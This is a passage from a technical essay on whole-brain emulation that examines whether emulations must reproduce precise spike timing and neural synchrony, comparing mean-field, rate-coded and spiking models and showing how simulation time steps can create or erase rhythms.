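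In 1996, Carl van Vreeswijk and Haim Sompolinsky had given a theoretical reason to expect such sensitivity. In their balanced networks, each neuron receives strong excitation and strong inhibition that almost cancel. Suppose that 100 excitatory and 100 inhibitory spikes, on average, reach a neuron within 10 ms, and that each moves its voltage by 0.5 millivolts. The average effects, 50 millivolts up and 50 down, cancel, but if the spikes arrive at random, the voltage still varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √200, or about 7 millivolts. The neuron fires whenever this variation carries it over the threshold, so it fires irregularly even if nothing in the network is random, and one extra or missing spike can decide whether it fires. Such a network is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow until two nearly identical runs are no more alike than two unrelated ones.

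Larger models behave in the same way. Izhikevich and Edelman (2008), in *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, based the long-range wiring of their model on brain scans. When Izhikevich ran it without noise and altered one spike among millions, the firing of the whole network reorganised completely within half a second. The dynamic core has hundreds of milliseconds to become integrated, so Edelman's hypothesis can hardly require an exact sequence of spikes if one altered spike changes the sequence in his own model within that time.

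Nolte and colleagues separated the effects of chaos and noise in a simulated cortex. They saved its complete state and resumed it twice, changing only the random numbers that determined the noise. Within 20 ms, the neurons' voltages had diverged more than half as far as they would between unrelated runs. They then fixed the noise and, in one of two runs, gave every neuron an extremely weak 0.1 ms pulse of current. The pulse changed the spike times of only about 108 neurons, most of them by less than 0.05 ms, but eventually the two runs differed about as much as the runs with different noise had.

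A more accurate copy would therefore not stay in step with the brain for much longer. If differences grow tenfold every 50 ms, an emulation that starts with an error of one part in a million would stop following the brain's trajectory after 300 ms, and one 1,000 times more accurate would last only 150 ms longer. Even a perfect copy would diverge, because it could not predict which synapses in the living brain would release neurotransmitter, and the brain itself would not repeat the same spikes if restarted from the same state.

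### Matching the statistics of timing

An emulation can instead aim to match the statistics of the brain's spike timing. *Information theoretic analysis of proprioceptive encoding during finger flexion*, a study of monkeys, distinguishes codes that depend on exactly repeated spike sequences from codes that depend on average features of spike trains, such as the proportion of synchronous spikes or the power in a frequency band. Noise and chaos make it impossible for an emulation to copy the exact sequences, but it can still have the right average features.

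In the earlier example, neurons A and B each fire 40 times a second. Suppose that in the living brain about 28 of A's spikes each second coincide with one of B's. The emulation should also produce about 28 coincidences, but they needn't be the same 28. If each spike has an independent 70 per cent chance of coinciding, the number varies from second to second with a standard deviation of about three. A count of 25 or 31 would therefore be normal, but a count of 13, the number expected from independent neurons, would show that the emulation had lost the synchrony.

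The builders would also need to match how synchrony changes with the stimulus and the state of the brain, including which neurons take part. The spike-level requirement is that particular neurons fire together, and chaos doesn't make the choice of neurons arbitrary. If connections and stimuli determine the groups, an emulation that copies the connections could form the right groups at slightly different moments. To decide how close the match must be, researchers could present a stimulus many times and compare how much the emulation's responses differ from the brain's with how much the brain's responses differ from one another.

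Simulations support this distinction between predictable spikes and synchronous ones. When Nolte and colleagues adjusted their model from asynchronous to strongly synchronous activity, its runs diverged about as quickly at every level of synchrony. The neurons could be highly synchronous within a run even though their spike times differed between runs. Spike counts over a second varied much less than they would if the neurons fired at random.

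### Does noise favour a rate code?

London and colleagues go further and conclude that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates. They calculate that amplified noise moves a neuron's voltage by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts. To fire with 1 ms precision despite this noise, a neuron would need its voltage to rise by twice that amount within 1 ms. In their recordings, such rises occurred about once every three hours per neuron. Rises fast enough for 5 ms precision occurred less than once every 100 seconds.

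In a population of 10,000 neurons, that would mean fewer than 100 spikes a second with a precision of 5 ms, or two or three in each cycle of a 40 Hz rhythm. If the same were true of awake people, von der Malsburg's tightly synchronous groups would be very hard to sustain. A loose gamma rhythm would still be possible, because it needs only a small change in each neuron's chance of firing.

The estimate may be too low. The rats were under anaesthesia, and London and colleagues acknowledge that fast rises may be more common in waking animals. They add that precisely timed input to a single dendrite can trigger a precise spike without a large change at the cell body, although researchers had shown this only in slices. *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* cites recordings from living animals in which long quiet periods alternated with large, brief rises in voltage, as would happen if many inputs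 arrived together.

London and colleagues also argue that a network that amplifies every disturbance soon loses the information about where the disturbance began, so its activity can't show which neuron fired the extra spike. A preprint by Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues, *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* (2025), provides evidence against this, at least over short periods. They used light to trigger a few spikes in single neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice, and about 15 per cent of the neighbours they recorded fired more within 132 ms. From the neighbours' activity, a computer could identify which of up to ten neurons had received the light about 60 per cent of the time. The information faded quickly once the light went off.

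This doesn't show that precise timing matters. Each frame of their recordings lasted 22 ms, almost a whole gamma cycle, and Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that tight synchrony isn't strictly necessary for a few spikes to have a widespread effect. Which neuron fired may matter more than exactly when it fired. A rate-coded emulation with a unit for every neuron could preserve that information, but a mean-field model could not.

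### When the stimulus sets the timing

Defenders of precise timing can reply that spontaneous activity is the wrong test. London and colleagues accept that rapidly changing stimuli can evoke spikes with millisecond timing, and they limit their conclusion to slowly changing stimuli and higher-order computations. The responses in Hires's mice were evoked by touch.

Nolte and colleagues found a similar contrast in their model. They gave it spike trains recorded from the thalamus of rats during whisker movements. The thalamus supplied only 7 per cent of the connections onto neurons in layer 4, the cortical layer where most of this input arrives, and a smaller share in deeper layers. Even so, some neurons fired at nearly the same times on all 30 runs. Noise still made the runs diverge, but the shared input repeatedly brought them back together. For most of the reliable neurons, direct input from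 the thalamus wasn't enough. When the team replaced the signals from other cortical neurons with recordings of spontaneous activity, most of the reliability disappeared.

The simulation probably overstates the reliability of a living brain, since every run received identical spikes from the thalamus. The measure also tolerated small timing differences, because it blurred each spike with a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 ms. By that measure, two single spikes 2 ms apart score 0.96 out of 1. Nolte and colleagues claim only that the cortex can use individual spike times, not that it generally does.

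The evoked responses also depended on a narrow balance between excitation and inhibition, which Nolte and colleagues varied by changing the simulated calcium concentration around the neurons. Spike times became less reliable with less calcium, while more calcium caused all-or-nothing bursts. Their earlier work had shown that the network distinguished poorly between stimuli when it burst this way. An emulation could therefore have realistic firing rates at rest and still respond wrongly to a touch or a sound, so its builders would also need to test its timing with changing stimuli.

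This kind of precision could matter most to consciousness during ordinary waking perception, when eye movements give the visual cortex a new image about four times a second. It is less likely to be necessary for all experience, because people dream vividly with little sensory input, when no rapidly changing stimulus keeps their spikes precisely timed.

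## Rate, mean-field and spiking models compared

A model can preserve only the timing that its variables can express. Models that track averages do not represent which neurons fire together, but some can represent synchronous spiking without representing individual spikes.

### Rhythms without spikes

In 1972 Hugh Wilson and Jack Cowan published equations for the average activity of two connected populations, one excitatory and one inhibitory. In the simplified form that *Bidirectionally Regulating Gamma Oscillations in Wilson-Cowan Model by Self-Feedback Loops* uses to study gamma rhythms, E and I are the two firing rates:

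$$\tau_E\frac{dE}{dt}=-E+G_E(w_{EE}E-w_{EI}I+h_E)$$

$$\tau_I\frac{dI}{dt}=-I+G_I(w_{IE}E-w_{II}I+h_I)$$

The w terms are connection strengths, the h terms are inputs from outside, and the G functions convert total input into a firing rate. Without input, each rate decays towards zero with its own time constant τ.

A rhythm arises because inhibition (I) lags behind excitation (E). When E rises, it drives I up, and I then suppresses E. With E low, I falls and E recovers. According to *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics*, the 1972 paper proved that the system oscillates for one class of stimuli and shows hysteresis for others, meaning that its activity depends on its history as well as its present input.

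These rhythms can be as fast as gamma. Suppose that both time constants are 10 ms and the inhibitory population doesn't inhibit itself. Let g stand for a connection strength multiplied by the steepness of the receiving population's G function at the steady state. The steady state becomes unstable when g_EE exceeds 2, and the frequency at which the rhythm begins is

$$f=\frac{\sqrt{g_{EI}\,g_{IE}-1}}{2\pi\tau}$$

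Two oscillating variables are enough to produce the rhythm, and its frequency is 40 Hz if the product of the two remaining gains is 7.3.

The Wilson–Cowan equations leave out some dynamics as well as detail. They average over time in a way that ties the share of neurons recovering from a spike to the share that are active. *Beyond Wilson–Cowan dynamics* describes a model that tracks the recovering share separately and can produce oscillations and chaos even without inhibition.

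### A fast rhythm from neurons that rarely fire

The Wilson–Cowan equations don't specify how individual neurons fire during a rhythm. Each neuron might fire once per cycle, or each might fire rarely and at random, with a probability that rises and falls over the cycle. Brunel and Hakim, in *Fast global oscillations in networks of integrate-and-fire neurons with low firing rates*, showed that the second pattern can arise in a very simple spiking network.

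They simulated 5,000 identical inhibitory integrate-and-fire neurons. Each received connections from 1,000 others, chosen at random, and random excitatory input from outside the network. An inhibitory spike lowered the receiving neuron's voltage by 0.1 millivolts after a "synaptic time" of 2 ms, which mainly represents how long a synaptic current lasts. The neurons fired irregularly, about five times a second, but the population's activity rose and fell about every 7 ms, or roughly 140 times a second.

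When activity happens to rise, the neurons inhibit one another more strongly one synaptic time later, and activity falls. Inhibition then weakens and activity rises again. For the rhythm to appear, this change in shared inhibition must stand out from the random fluctuations in each neuron's voltage. Brunel and Hakim estimate the condition as

$$\frac{CJ\nu\tau}{\sigma}\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{\delta}}$$

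where C is the number of inhibitory connections onto each neuron, J the effect of one spike, ν the firing rate, τ the membrane time constant (20 ms here), σ the size of the voltage noise and δ the synaptic time. In their simulation the right side is 3.2 and the top of the left side is 10 millivolts. The network generates about 1 millivolt of noise itself. With another 1 millivolt from outside, the left side is about 7, and the simulated rhythm was strong. With 5 millivolts from outside it is about 2, and the rhythm was heavily damped.

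About 3.5 per cent of the 5,000 neurons, or 175, fire in each cycle. If their firing is otherwise independent, any given five neurons would all fire in the same cycle only about once in 37 hours. Like the 10,000 loosely synchronised neurons in the earlier example, the population has a clear rhythm but no groups that repeatedly fire together.

Brunel and Hakim replaced the individual neurons with an equation for how voltages are distributed across the population, and its predictions agreed well with their simulations. A rate-coded emulation could also keep this rhythm if it averaged over windows much shorter than 7 ms.

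The rhythm is faster than gamma, but its period depends mainly on the synaptic time. If the period were proportional to the synaptic time, a synaptic time of about 7 ms would give a 40 Hz rhythm. In a finite network, random variation in how many neurons fire makes the phase of the rhythm wander, though less so in larger networks. A mean-field model that treats the population as infinite will therefore produce too regular a rhythm unless its builders add noise.

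### Adding the average voltage

Older rate equations generally assume that neurons fire independently, so they work poorly when many neurons spike at once. Montbrió, Pazó and Roxin derived equations without this assumption in *Macroscopic description for networks of spiking neurons* (2015). They began with quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons, whose voltage V changes at a rate of V² plus the input current. The voltage therefore rises faster and faster until the neuron spikes and resets.

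Each neuron also has its own constant background current. Montbrió and colleagues assumed that at any moment, the voltages of neurons with the same background current follow a Lorentzian distribution, a curve with one peak and heavy tails. The centre of the curve is the average voltage. Its half-width is π times the firing rate, because the neurons in the upper tail are the ones about to spike. If the background currents also follow a Lorentzian distribution, the whole population needs only two equations, one for its firing rate r and one for its mean voltage v:

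$$\frac{dr}{dt}=\frac{\Delta}{\pi}+2rv$$

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=v^2+\bar\eta+Jr+I(t)-\pi^2r^2$$

Here η̄ and Δ are the centre and half-width of the distribution of background currents, J is the strength of the connections and I(t) is any input that all the neurons share. The last term pulls the mean voltage down when firing is high, taking the place of the individual neurons' resets.

Montbrió and colleagues compared the two equations with a simulation of 10,000 spiking neurons. When they switched on a steady current, the population's firing rate oscillated several times before settling. The equations reproduced this oscillation, which traditional rate models do not produce. It occurs because the current makes many neurons spike at nearly the same time. They then reset and spike together again, until differences in their background currents spread out their spike times.

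If the neurons aren't connected, the equations give a damped oscillation with a frequency equal to the firing rate, so a typical neuron fires about once per cycle. In Brunel and Hakim's network, a neuron fires in about one of every 29 cycles. The builders of a mean-field emulation would have to know which of these rhythms a piece of cortex has, because a field recording might look much the same for both.

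The extra variable also changes which networks can oscillate. *Firing rate equations require a spike synchrony mechanism* (2017) argues that rate equations need such a mechanism to describe fast rhythms in inhibitory networks correctly. In a Wilson–Cowan model of a single inhibitory population whose synaptic currents fade gradually, the rate and the inhibition each decay on their own, and any disturbance dies away unless the modeller adds a delay. In Montbrió and colleagues' equations, the same synapses make the steady state unstable if the neurons are similar enough, so a rhythm can grow. An emulation built from the older equations could have the right connections and average rates and still lack a rhythm that the spiking neurons would produce.

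### When a measure of synchrony misleads

The two variables also determine a measure of synchrony called the Kuramoto order parameter, Z. A modeller first converts each neuron's voltage into a phase θ, using V = tan(θ/2), so that a voltage of zero corresponds to 0 degrees and a spike occurs at 180 degrees. Z is the average of unit-length arrows pointing in these directions, and its length |Z| runs from 0 to 1. |Z| resembles vector strength, but it is calculated across all the neurons at one moment instead of across one neuron's spikes over time.

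Montbrió and colleagues found an exact formula connecting Z to the rate and voltage:

$$Z=\frac{1-W^*}{1+W^*},\qquad W=\pi r+iv$$

The asterisk reverses the sign of the imaginary part, which is the voltage. If the mean voltage is zero, W is π times the rate. The table gives rates in spikes per second, assuming that one unit of the model's time is 10 ms.

| W | Spikes per second per neuron | Length of Z | What the neurons are doing |
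|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.82 | Mostly resting at similar voltages |
| 1 | 32 | 0 | Spread evenly over all phases |
| 10 | 318 | 0.82 | Mostly near the moment of spiking |

When W is 0.1, half the neurons have phases within about 11 degrees of zero. The population counts as highly synchronous because its neurons are resting at similar voltages, though few of them are spiking. When W is 10, |Z| is the same, but about a third of the neurons would fire in the next millisecond. |Z| alone can't distinguish a nearly silent population from one firing in a burst.

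The population that Montbrió and colleagues simulated can also have a high |Z| without a rhythm. With the connection strength and background currents they used, the equations have two stable states, a quiet one with |Z| of about 0.90 and an active one with |Z| of about 0.53. The firing rate is constant in both, so neither has a rhythm. Anyone comparing an emulation with a brain should therefore calculate |Z| and also check whether the population's firing rate rises in short bursts.

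### What the averages leave out

The equations of Montbrió and colleagues are exact only for an infinitely large population in which every neuron connects to every other, the differences between neurons stay fixed, and the background currents follow a Lorentzian distribution. But simulations with bell-shaped or uniform distributions of current behaved very similarly, and simulations of identical neurons driven by independent random noise agreed qualitatively. The two-variable version above also assumes that synapses act instantly, though the framework can include slower synapses and gap junctions.

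Cortical connections are sparse, however, and irregular firing like that in Brunel and Hakim's network comes partly from each neuron receiving a different random sample of spikes. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* describes the two-variable model as richer than the Wilson–Cowan equations and more closely connected to the underlying spiking neurons. But that connection is exact for a particular idealised network, so an emulation of real cortex would still need testing against recordings.

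The greatest loss is the identity of the neurons. In one of Montbrió and colleagues' simulations, a rapidly alternating current made the population chaotic. Each peak in its firing rate came from a cluster of neurons with similar background currents, and the clusters varied irregularly in size. The two equations can generate such peaks but don't show which neurons produced them. A larger set of equations, with a separate rate and voltage for each level of background current, would show which levels took part, but it still couldn't distinguish between neurons with the same current.

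Binding by synchrony depends on this information. Suppose a scene contains a red square and a red diamond, and one population of neurons responds to red. In von der Malsburg's scheme, some of these neurons should fire in sync with the neurons for the square's edges and others with those for the diamond's. A model with one rate and one mean voltage for the whole red population can't represent this division. The Lorentzian curve has a single peak, so it can't describe a population split into two groups that fire half a cycle apart.

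Dividing the red population into smaller ones, perhaps one for each part of the visual field, would work if the same neurons always grouped together. But in von der Malsburg's scheme the groups keep changing, and no fixed division could represent them unless its populations were about as small as single neurons.

### Models built by the theorists

Edelman and Tononi used both spiking and non-spiking models. In *Neural dynamics in a model of the thalamocortical system*, Lumer, Edelman and Tononi (1997) simulated the layers of the cortex and its loops with the thalamus, and studied how fast synchronous rhythms emerge from them. In the second part, they tested the role of synchrony by perturbing spike timing.

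In a spiking model, an experimenter can shift each spike by a few milliseconds and leave the number of spikes almost unchanged. If the network then behaves differently, its behaviour depends on spike timing, at least in that model. This test is impossible in a rate-coded model, which has no spikes to move.

Darwin VIII, a robot built by Edelman's group, simulated the average activity of groups of neurons instead of individual spikes. *Mobile brain-based device for use in a real world environment*, a 2009 patent by Seth, McKinstry and colleagues, describes its simulated nervous system of 53,450 units in 28 areas, with about 1.7 million connections. Each unit represents the activity of roughly 100 neurons averaged over about 100 ms, and has a mean firing rate and a phase that can take 32 values. Seth and colleagues added the phase to represent relative timing with less computation than simulating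 spikes in real time would take.

At each step, a unit's inputs add up to a curve over the 32 phases. The unit's next phase is random, but more likely to be one where the curve is high, so it tends to match the phase of its strongest inputs. In a test network, three units reached the same phase within ten steps when they had reentrant connections and never synchronised without them.

The robot explored a small enclosure with coloured shapes on the walls. During training, a tone drew it towards one shape, such as a red diamond, and the distracting shapes shared the target's colour or form. With the tone off, the robot kept the target centred in its view more than 80 per cent of the time. This held for all four target shapes and for three versions of the nervous system with different random connections.

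Units responding to the target shared one phase and those responding to the distracter shared another. When the robot saw a red diamond and a red square, the units for red split into two groups, one in phase with the units for the diamond's diagonal lines and the other with the units for the square's horizontal lines. A mean-field model with one phase for the whole red area could not split this way. Darwin VIII could because it had 300 units for red in simulated V4 alone, each with its own phase.

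In *Visual binding, reentry, and neuronal synchrony in a physically situated brain-based device*, Seth, McKinstry and colleagues conclude that the task required both reentry and synchrony. They removed many of the reentrant connections between areas and amplified the remaining signals to compensate. The median correlation between the phases of different areas fell from 0.36 to 0.21, or to 0.17 when they removed the connections before training, and the robot could no longer reliably distinguish the shapes.

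This is good evidence that the model needed reentry, but weaker evidence that it needed synchrony, since removing the connections changed both the phases and the signals passing between areas. A better control would scramble the phases and leave the connections in place. The shapes were also in different places, so location rather than phase might have linked each shape's features, as Shadlen and Movshon suggested for colour and orientation.

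### Does Darwin VIII have a dynamic core?

Darwin VIII meets some of the requirements of Edelman and Tononi's hypothesis without spikes. Its units represent groups of neurons, the level at which the hypothesis is also stated, and reentrant connections link these units into circuits spread over many areas. These circuits form and dissolve as the robot moves. The model is therefore evidence that reentry and a form of synchrony between groups can operate without spikes.

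It is much less clear that the model integrates quickly enough. Each step took about 100 ms of real time, so the ten steps the three-unit network needed would take about a second, which is longer than the 1998 hypothesis allows. The units may synchronise faster when they are already partly aligned, but the three-unit result doesn't show that.

The hypothesis also requires a very large repertoire of states, but the robot distinguished only four shapes. The 32 possible phases give each unit at most 5 bits of variety, or 1,500 bits for 300 independent units. If all 300 shared one phase, their phases would have only 5 bits in total. Firing rates would add more, but Seth and colleagues report correlations and behaviour, which don't show how many states the whole system could enter. Finding out would require the measures of integration and complexity that Edelman and Tononi had defined.

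It is also unclear whether the two circuits form a single dynamic core. A person looking at a diamond and a square sees both in one scene. Different phases keep the features of the two shapes apart, but a dynamic core must also unite them, and the robot can choose a target without uniting them.

Finally, the model assumes that the neurons within each unit are synchronised. A unit has a phase but no measure of how closely its 100 neurons follow it. In a real group, jitter would weaken the rhythm's effect on other neurons. Montbrió and colleagues derive their second variable from the behaviour of the spiking neurons, so it captures the loss of synchrony as neurons drift apart. Darwin VIII's phase isn't derived this way. Darwin VIII can illustrate what synchrony between groups might do, but it can't show whether groups of real neurons would synchronise.

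### What current emulations use

Many models of the human brain divide it into regions and use mean-field equations for each one. *Virtual Brain Inference (VBI), a flexible and integrative toolkit* includes a version in which each region has its own Wilson–Cowan equations and receives weighted input from the others. Researchers use such models to simulate field potentials and EEG, for example in work on Parkinson's disease. Matching an EEG rhythm would be evidence about the population-level requirement, but only for populations as large as the model's regions.

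Models built from wiring diagrams more often represent single neurons. The fruit fly is the most advanced case, because researchers have mapped the connections of its entire adult brain. Spiking models now cover the whole fly brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that whole-brain fly models have predicted neural responses and the functions of feeding and grooming circuits. They describe comparable work in other animals as narrower or less complete.

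| Organism | What models have reproduced or attempted | Largest recordings of single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | Basic behaviours, with a simulated body and environment | About half of its neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | Signals that control eye position; swimming in response to moving scenes | About 80 per cent of the brain |
| Fruit fly | Neural responses; circuit functions in feeding and grooming | Tens of thousands of neurons |
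| Mouse | Detailed cortical circuits, with much of the wiring inferred | About a million cortical neurons |
| Human | Feasibility runs near full scale, with simplified neurons | Very small volumes, in patients |

Zanichelli and colleagues grade models separately on how they represent neurons and on their temporal resolution. Their scale for neurons resembles the range from rate-coded to detailed biophysical emulations. Their scale for time runs from no concept of time, through hundreds of milliseconds and the timescale of spikes, to microseconds. A model can rank high on one scale and low on the other. Montbrió and colleagues' equations can follow a population from one millisecond to the next without representing individual neurons, whereas a network with a unit for every neuron might update its firing rates only every 100 ms.

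Coarser models need less computing hardware, which is one reason to choose them. For a whole mouse brain, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that models with point neurons or five-compartment neurons need around 10¹⁴ operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single leading graphics processor could do the arithmetic, but it holds at most 288 gigabytes, so the simulation would need four to seven of them for memory alone. Communication between the processors adds further overhead.

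A model can use spikes without anyone having checked their timing. Most of the largest recordings come from calcium imaging, which tracks neurons through a slow chemical signal and typically takes 1 to 30 images a second. Even at 30 a second, each image covers 33 ms, longer than a 40 Hz cycle. Neurons A and B in the earlier example would look much the same whether their spikes were aligned or offset. A spiking fly model could match such recordings very well and still have the wrong neurons firing together.

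Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond, but they record from only a few hundred to a few thousand neurons at once. Nobody has recorded single spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters uniquely, so two models might fit the same data equally well but differ in synchrony.

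Voltage imaging may close part of this gap. It can detect single spikes, and in larval zebrafish it now approaches tens of thousands of neurons at a useful speed, although only for short periods. Researchers could use such recordings to test whether a spiking model reproduces both the number of near-simultaneous spikes between particular neurons and the change in that number when the animal sees something new.

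## Time steps and event handling in spiking simulations

Comparing near-simultaneous spikes in a model with those in a brain is informative only if the model's spike times follow from its equations, but the simulation software can also affect them. It can make two spikes coincide that the equations would place apart, or produce a gamma rhythm that the simulated neurons shouldn't have. A spiking emulation could therefore lose some of the brain's synchrony or add synchrony of its own.

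### Steps, events and a mixture of both

Large spiking simulations usually advance in steps of a fixed length h, often 0.1 ms. In each step, the software updates every neuron by adding the input that has reached it, calculating its new voltage and checking whether the voltage has crossed the threshold. If it has, the software records a spike at the end of the step, resets the voltage and schedules the spike to reach other neurons after a delay.

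*Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations* (Morrison, Straube and colleagues, 2007) points out that the voltages can still be exact, because for many integrate-and-fire models one matrix multiplication carries a neuron's state from one step to the next without error. The spike times are less accurate, because the voltage could have crossed the threshold anywhere within the step.

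An event-driven simulation advances from one event to the next instead of in fixed time steps. According to *Continuous-Time Neural Networks Can Stably Memorize Random Spike Trains* (2024), the software repeatedly predicts when each neuron will next fire, given the spikes so far. It then jumps to the earliest event and updates its predictions for the neurons that the event affects.

Event-driven simulation becomes slow when neurons have many connections. If a neuron has 10,000 synapses and each delivers one spike a second, a spike arrives every 0.1 ms on average. The software must then update the neuron as often as a simulation with 0.1 ms steps would, and keep track of which event comes next. Event-driven simulation is also not always exact, because many neuron models have no formula for the next firing time and the software has to approximate it.

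Morrison and colleagues combined the two methods. All the neurons advance in common steps, but the software also records when each spike occurs within its step. For example, if the threshold is 20 millivolts and a neuron's voltage rises from 19.6 to 20.6 during a 1 ms step, a straight line between the two values puts the spike 0.4 ms into the step. A curve gives a better estimate. The method depends on the delay in signals between neurons. If the shortest delay in the network is at least one step, no spike can affect another neuron within the step in which it occurs, so the software can update the neurons one at a time.

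### What a grid does to spike times

When a simulation restricts spikes to a grid, it rounds each one up to the end of its step. *A Practical Guide to Tuning Spiking Neuronal Dynamics* (2025) gives the recorded time t′ of a spike that should occur at time t as

$$t'=\left\lceil \frac{t}{h}\right\rceil h$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Two spikes 0.3 ms apart have a 70 per cent chance of falling in the same 1 ms step and becoming simultaneous. Otherwise they end up 1 ms apart.

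This rounding has little direct effect on a gamma rhythm. Steps of 1 ms divide a 40 Hz cycle into 25 phases, 14.4 degrees apart, and steps of 0.1 ms divide it into 250 phases, 1.44 degrees apart. Rounding errors are spread evenly over a step of length h, so their standard deviation is h/√12, or 0.29 ms for a 1 ms step. The formula for jitter then gives a vector strength of 0.997 for spikes that would otherwise all fall at the same phase, a loss of about 0.3 per cent. At 80 Hz the loss is about 1 per cent. The brain's own jitter usually reduces vector strength by more than this.

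However, that calculation applies to rounding a finished recording. In a running simulation, each rounded spike affects what happens next, so the errors can build up. For example, two unconnected neurons whose voltages rise at constant rates might reach the threshold after 24.3 and 24.8 ms. They should drift apart by 0.5 ms per cycle and be half a cycle out of step after about 0.6 seconds. On a 1 ms grid, both fire after 25 ms, and if the software resets them to the same voltage, they stay synchronous for the rest of the run.

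One remedy is to subtract the threshold from the voltage instead of resetting the voltage to a fixed value, so that any excess carries over into the next cycle. According to *A Practical Guide to Tuning Spiking Neuronal Dynamics*, the firing-rate error then shrinks as the run gets longer. However, spikes can still occur only at the simulation's time steps.

The grid also restricts delays to whole numbers of steps, with a minimum of one step. With 1 ms steps, delays of 1.6 and 2.4 ms both become 2 ms, so two signals that should arrive 0.8 ms apart arrive together. Delays of 1.4 and 1.6 ms become 1 and 2 ms, which widens a gap of 0.2 ms to 1 ms.

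Rounding spike times up also delays spikes by half a step on average, which could slow a rhythm that depends on a short delay. If the period of Brunel and Hakim's 140 Hz rhythm is proportional to its 2 ms synaptic time, an extra 0.5 ms would slow it to about 110 Hz.

Finally, a simulator needs a rule for ordering spikes that fall in the same time step. Under the learning rule described earlier, an input that arrives 0.3 ms before the receiving neuron fires should strengthen the synapse by 98.5 per cent of the maximum. If rounding puts both spikes in the same step and the simulator treats the input as late, the synapse weakens by the maximum instead. Such ties are common when time steps are long. If two neurons should fire together on every cycle but each has 3 ms of jitter, about 9 per cent of their paired spikes will fall in the same 1 ms step. With 0.1 ms steps, about 1 per cent will.

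### A small network that synchronises too much or too little

Hansel, Mato and colleagues (1998), in *On Numerical Simulations of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks*, found that standard methods needed very small time steps to reproduce the synchrony of large integrate-and-fire networks. Shrinking the step is inefficient because halving it only halves the error. They proposed estimating when each neuron crossed the threshold within a step and using that time to correct its voltage after the reset. Shelley and Tao (2001), in *Efficient and Accurate Time-Stepping Schemes for Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Networks*, developed this into a more precise method, accurate to six digits with a step of 0.5 ms.

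Morrison and colleagues repeated Hansel's test on 128 identical neurons, each of which excited all the others. They measured synchrony by comparing how much the average voltage varies over time with how much individual voltages vary:

$$S=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t\left[\langle V_i(t)\rangle_i\right]}{\left\langle \mathrm{Var}_t[V_i(t)]\right\rangle_i}$$

Here V_i is the voltage of neuron i, the angle brackets average over neurons and Var_t is the variance over time. If the voltages all rise and fall together, S is 1. If 128 neurons vary independently with equal variance, S is 1/128.

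With spikes restricted to a grid, S was considerably wrong even at a step of about 0.03 ms, while the hybrid method preserved it accurately with steps of 0.25 ms. Getting the synchrony right to within about 1 per cent required individual spike times accurate to about 0.01 ms. Real cortical spikes typically vary by 1 ms or more, but an emulation's builders can't assume that errors smaller than this jitter are harmless. Unlike random jitter, rounding can push all the neurons towards the same grid points on every cycle.

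However, the network is close to a worst case because its neurons are identical and receive the same constant current, without noise. The grid's error also disappeared as the network approached an asynchronous state. The fluctuating input that real neurons receive should stop many small errors from accumulating.

Morrison and colleagues' larger test network, with 12,800 neurons, was chaotic, and they argue that the choice of time step doesn't matter there as long as it preserves the large-scale measures. As a rule of thumb, they suggest timing spikes about ten times more finely than the phenomenon being studied, which would mean about 0.3 ms for von der Malsburg's 3 ms coincidences. The 128-neuron network needed much finer timing, so the rule is only a starting point.

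Greater precision doesn't necessarily slow a simulation. Morrison and colleagues found that, for spike times accurate to better than 0.023 ms, the hybrid could simulate the larger network faster than the grid method because it could use longer steps. In a simulation spread over many processors, the extra timing information makes messages larger but not more frequent.

### A 40 Hz rhythm that came from the step size

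*Reproducing Polychronization* (Pauli, Weidel and colleagues, 2018) tested a published model by Eugene Izhikevich, who later built the large thalamocortical model with Edelman. The tested model has 1,000 neurons, connection delays of 1 to 20 ms, and synapses that change with experience. Izhikevich reported that it developed gamma rhythms and thousands of "polychronous groups", sets of neurons whose delays make them fire in a fixed, repeatable order. He linked these groups to attention and consciousness, among other things.

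The published code used 1 ms steps. Pauli and colleagues had this code, but their first version in NEST, a widely used simulator, produced only five groups in ten runs and lacked the strong gamma rhythm. Part of the discrepancy came from how the two programs handled events. The original processed incoming spikes at the start of a step, while NEST processed them at the end, which shifted their arrival by 1 ms. The programs also applied strengthening and weakening in different orders when two spikes arrived at a synapse in the same step. Once Pauli and colleagues matched these and other details, NEST reproduced every spike over five simulated hours.

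They then tested whether the results depended on the time step. One version calculated voltages every 0.1 ms but still allowed spikes only once per millisecond. Another used a 0.1 ms step for voltages, spikes and delays.

| Result | Original, 1 ms steps | Finer voltages, spikes every 1 ms | Everything at 0.1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate (spikes per second) | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.84 |
| Peak frequency of the rhythm | About 40 Hz | About 27 Hz | About 25 Hz |
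| Polychronous groups | 4,300 | 13,000 | 151 |

The 40 Hz rhythm disappeared once the voltages were accurate, even with spikes still on the 1 ms grid. It therefore came from errors in calculating the voltages, which had sometimes reached an impossible 1,000 millivolts. Moving spikes and delays to a 0.1 ms grid cut the number of groups by a factor of almost 90, so most of the groups found with accurate voltages on the 1 ms grid depended on artificial coincidences.

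The number of groups depends heavily on how the network is modelled and how groups are counted, which weakens any conclusion about whether real brains have them. In the original model, counting groups with at least five layers instead of seven raised the number from 4,305 to 27,116. Replacing the unusual background stimulation with a more realistic kind cut the number by about 90 per cent. The version with the finest time step also needed stronger synapses to make each spike as effective as before. But the firing rate hardly changed during the large drop, so a check on rates alone would have missed it.

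The 40 Hz result is more worrying for theories of consciousness. A researcher who looked only for a gamma rhythm could conclude that an emulation met the population-level requirement, even though a more accurate solution of the same equations would have no such rhythm.

### Comparing two simulators

Another way to look for software errors is to run the same model on different systems. Sacha van Albada and colleagues did this with a model of a small patch of cortex, containing about 80,000 neurons and 0.3 billion synapses. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* describes how they ran it in NEST on a computer cluster and on SpiNNaker, a machine built to simulate neurons. SpiNNaker uses fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers less precisely, but the two systems reached similar accuracy.

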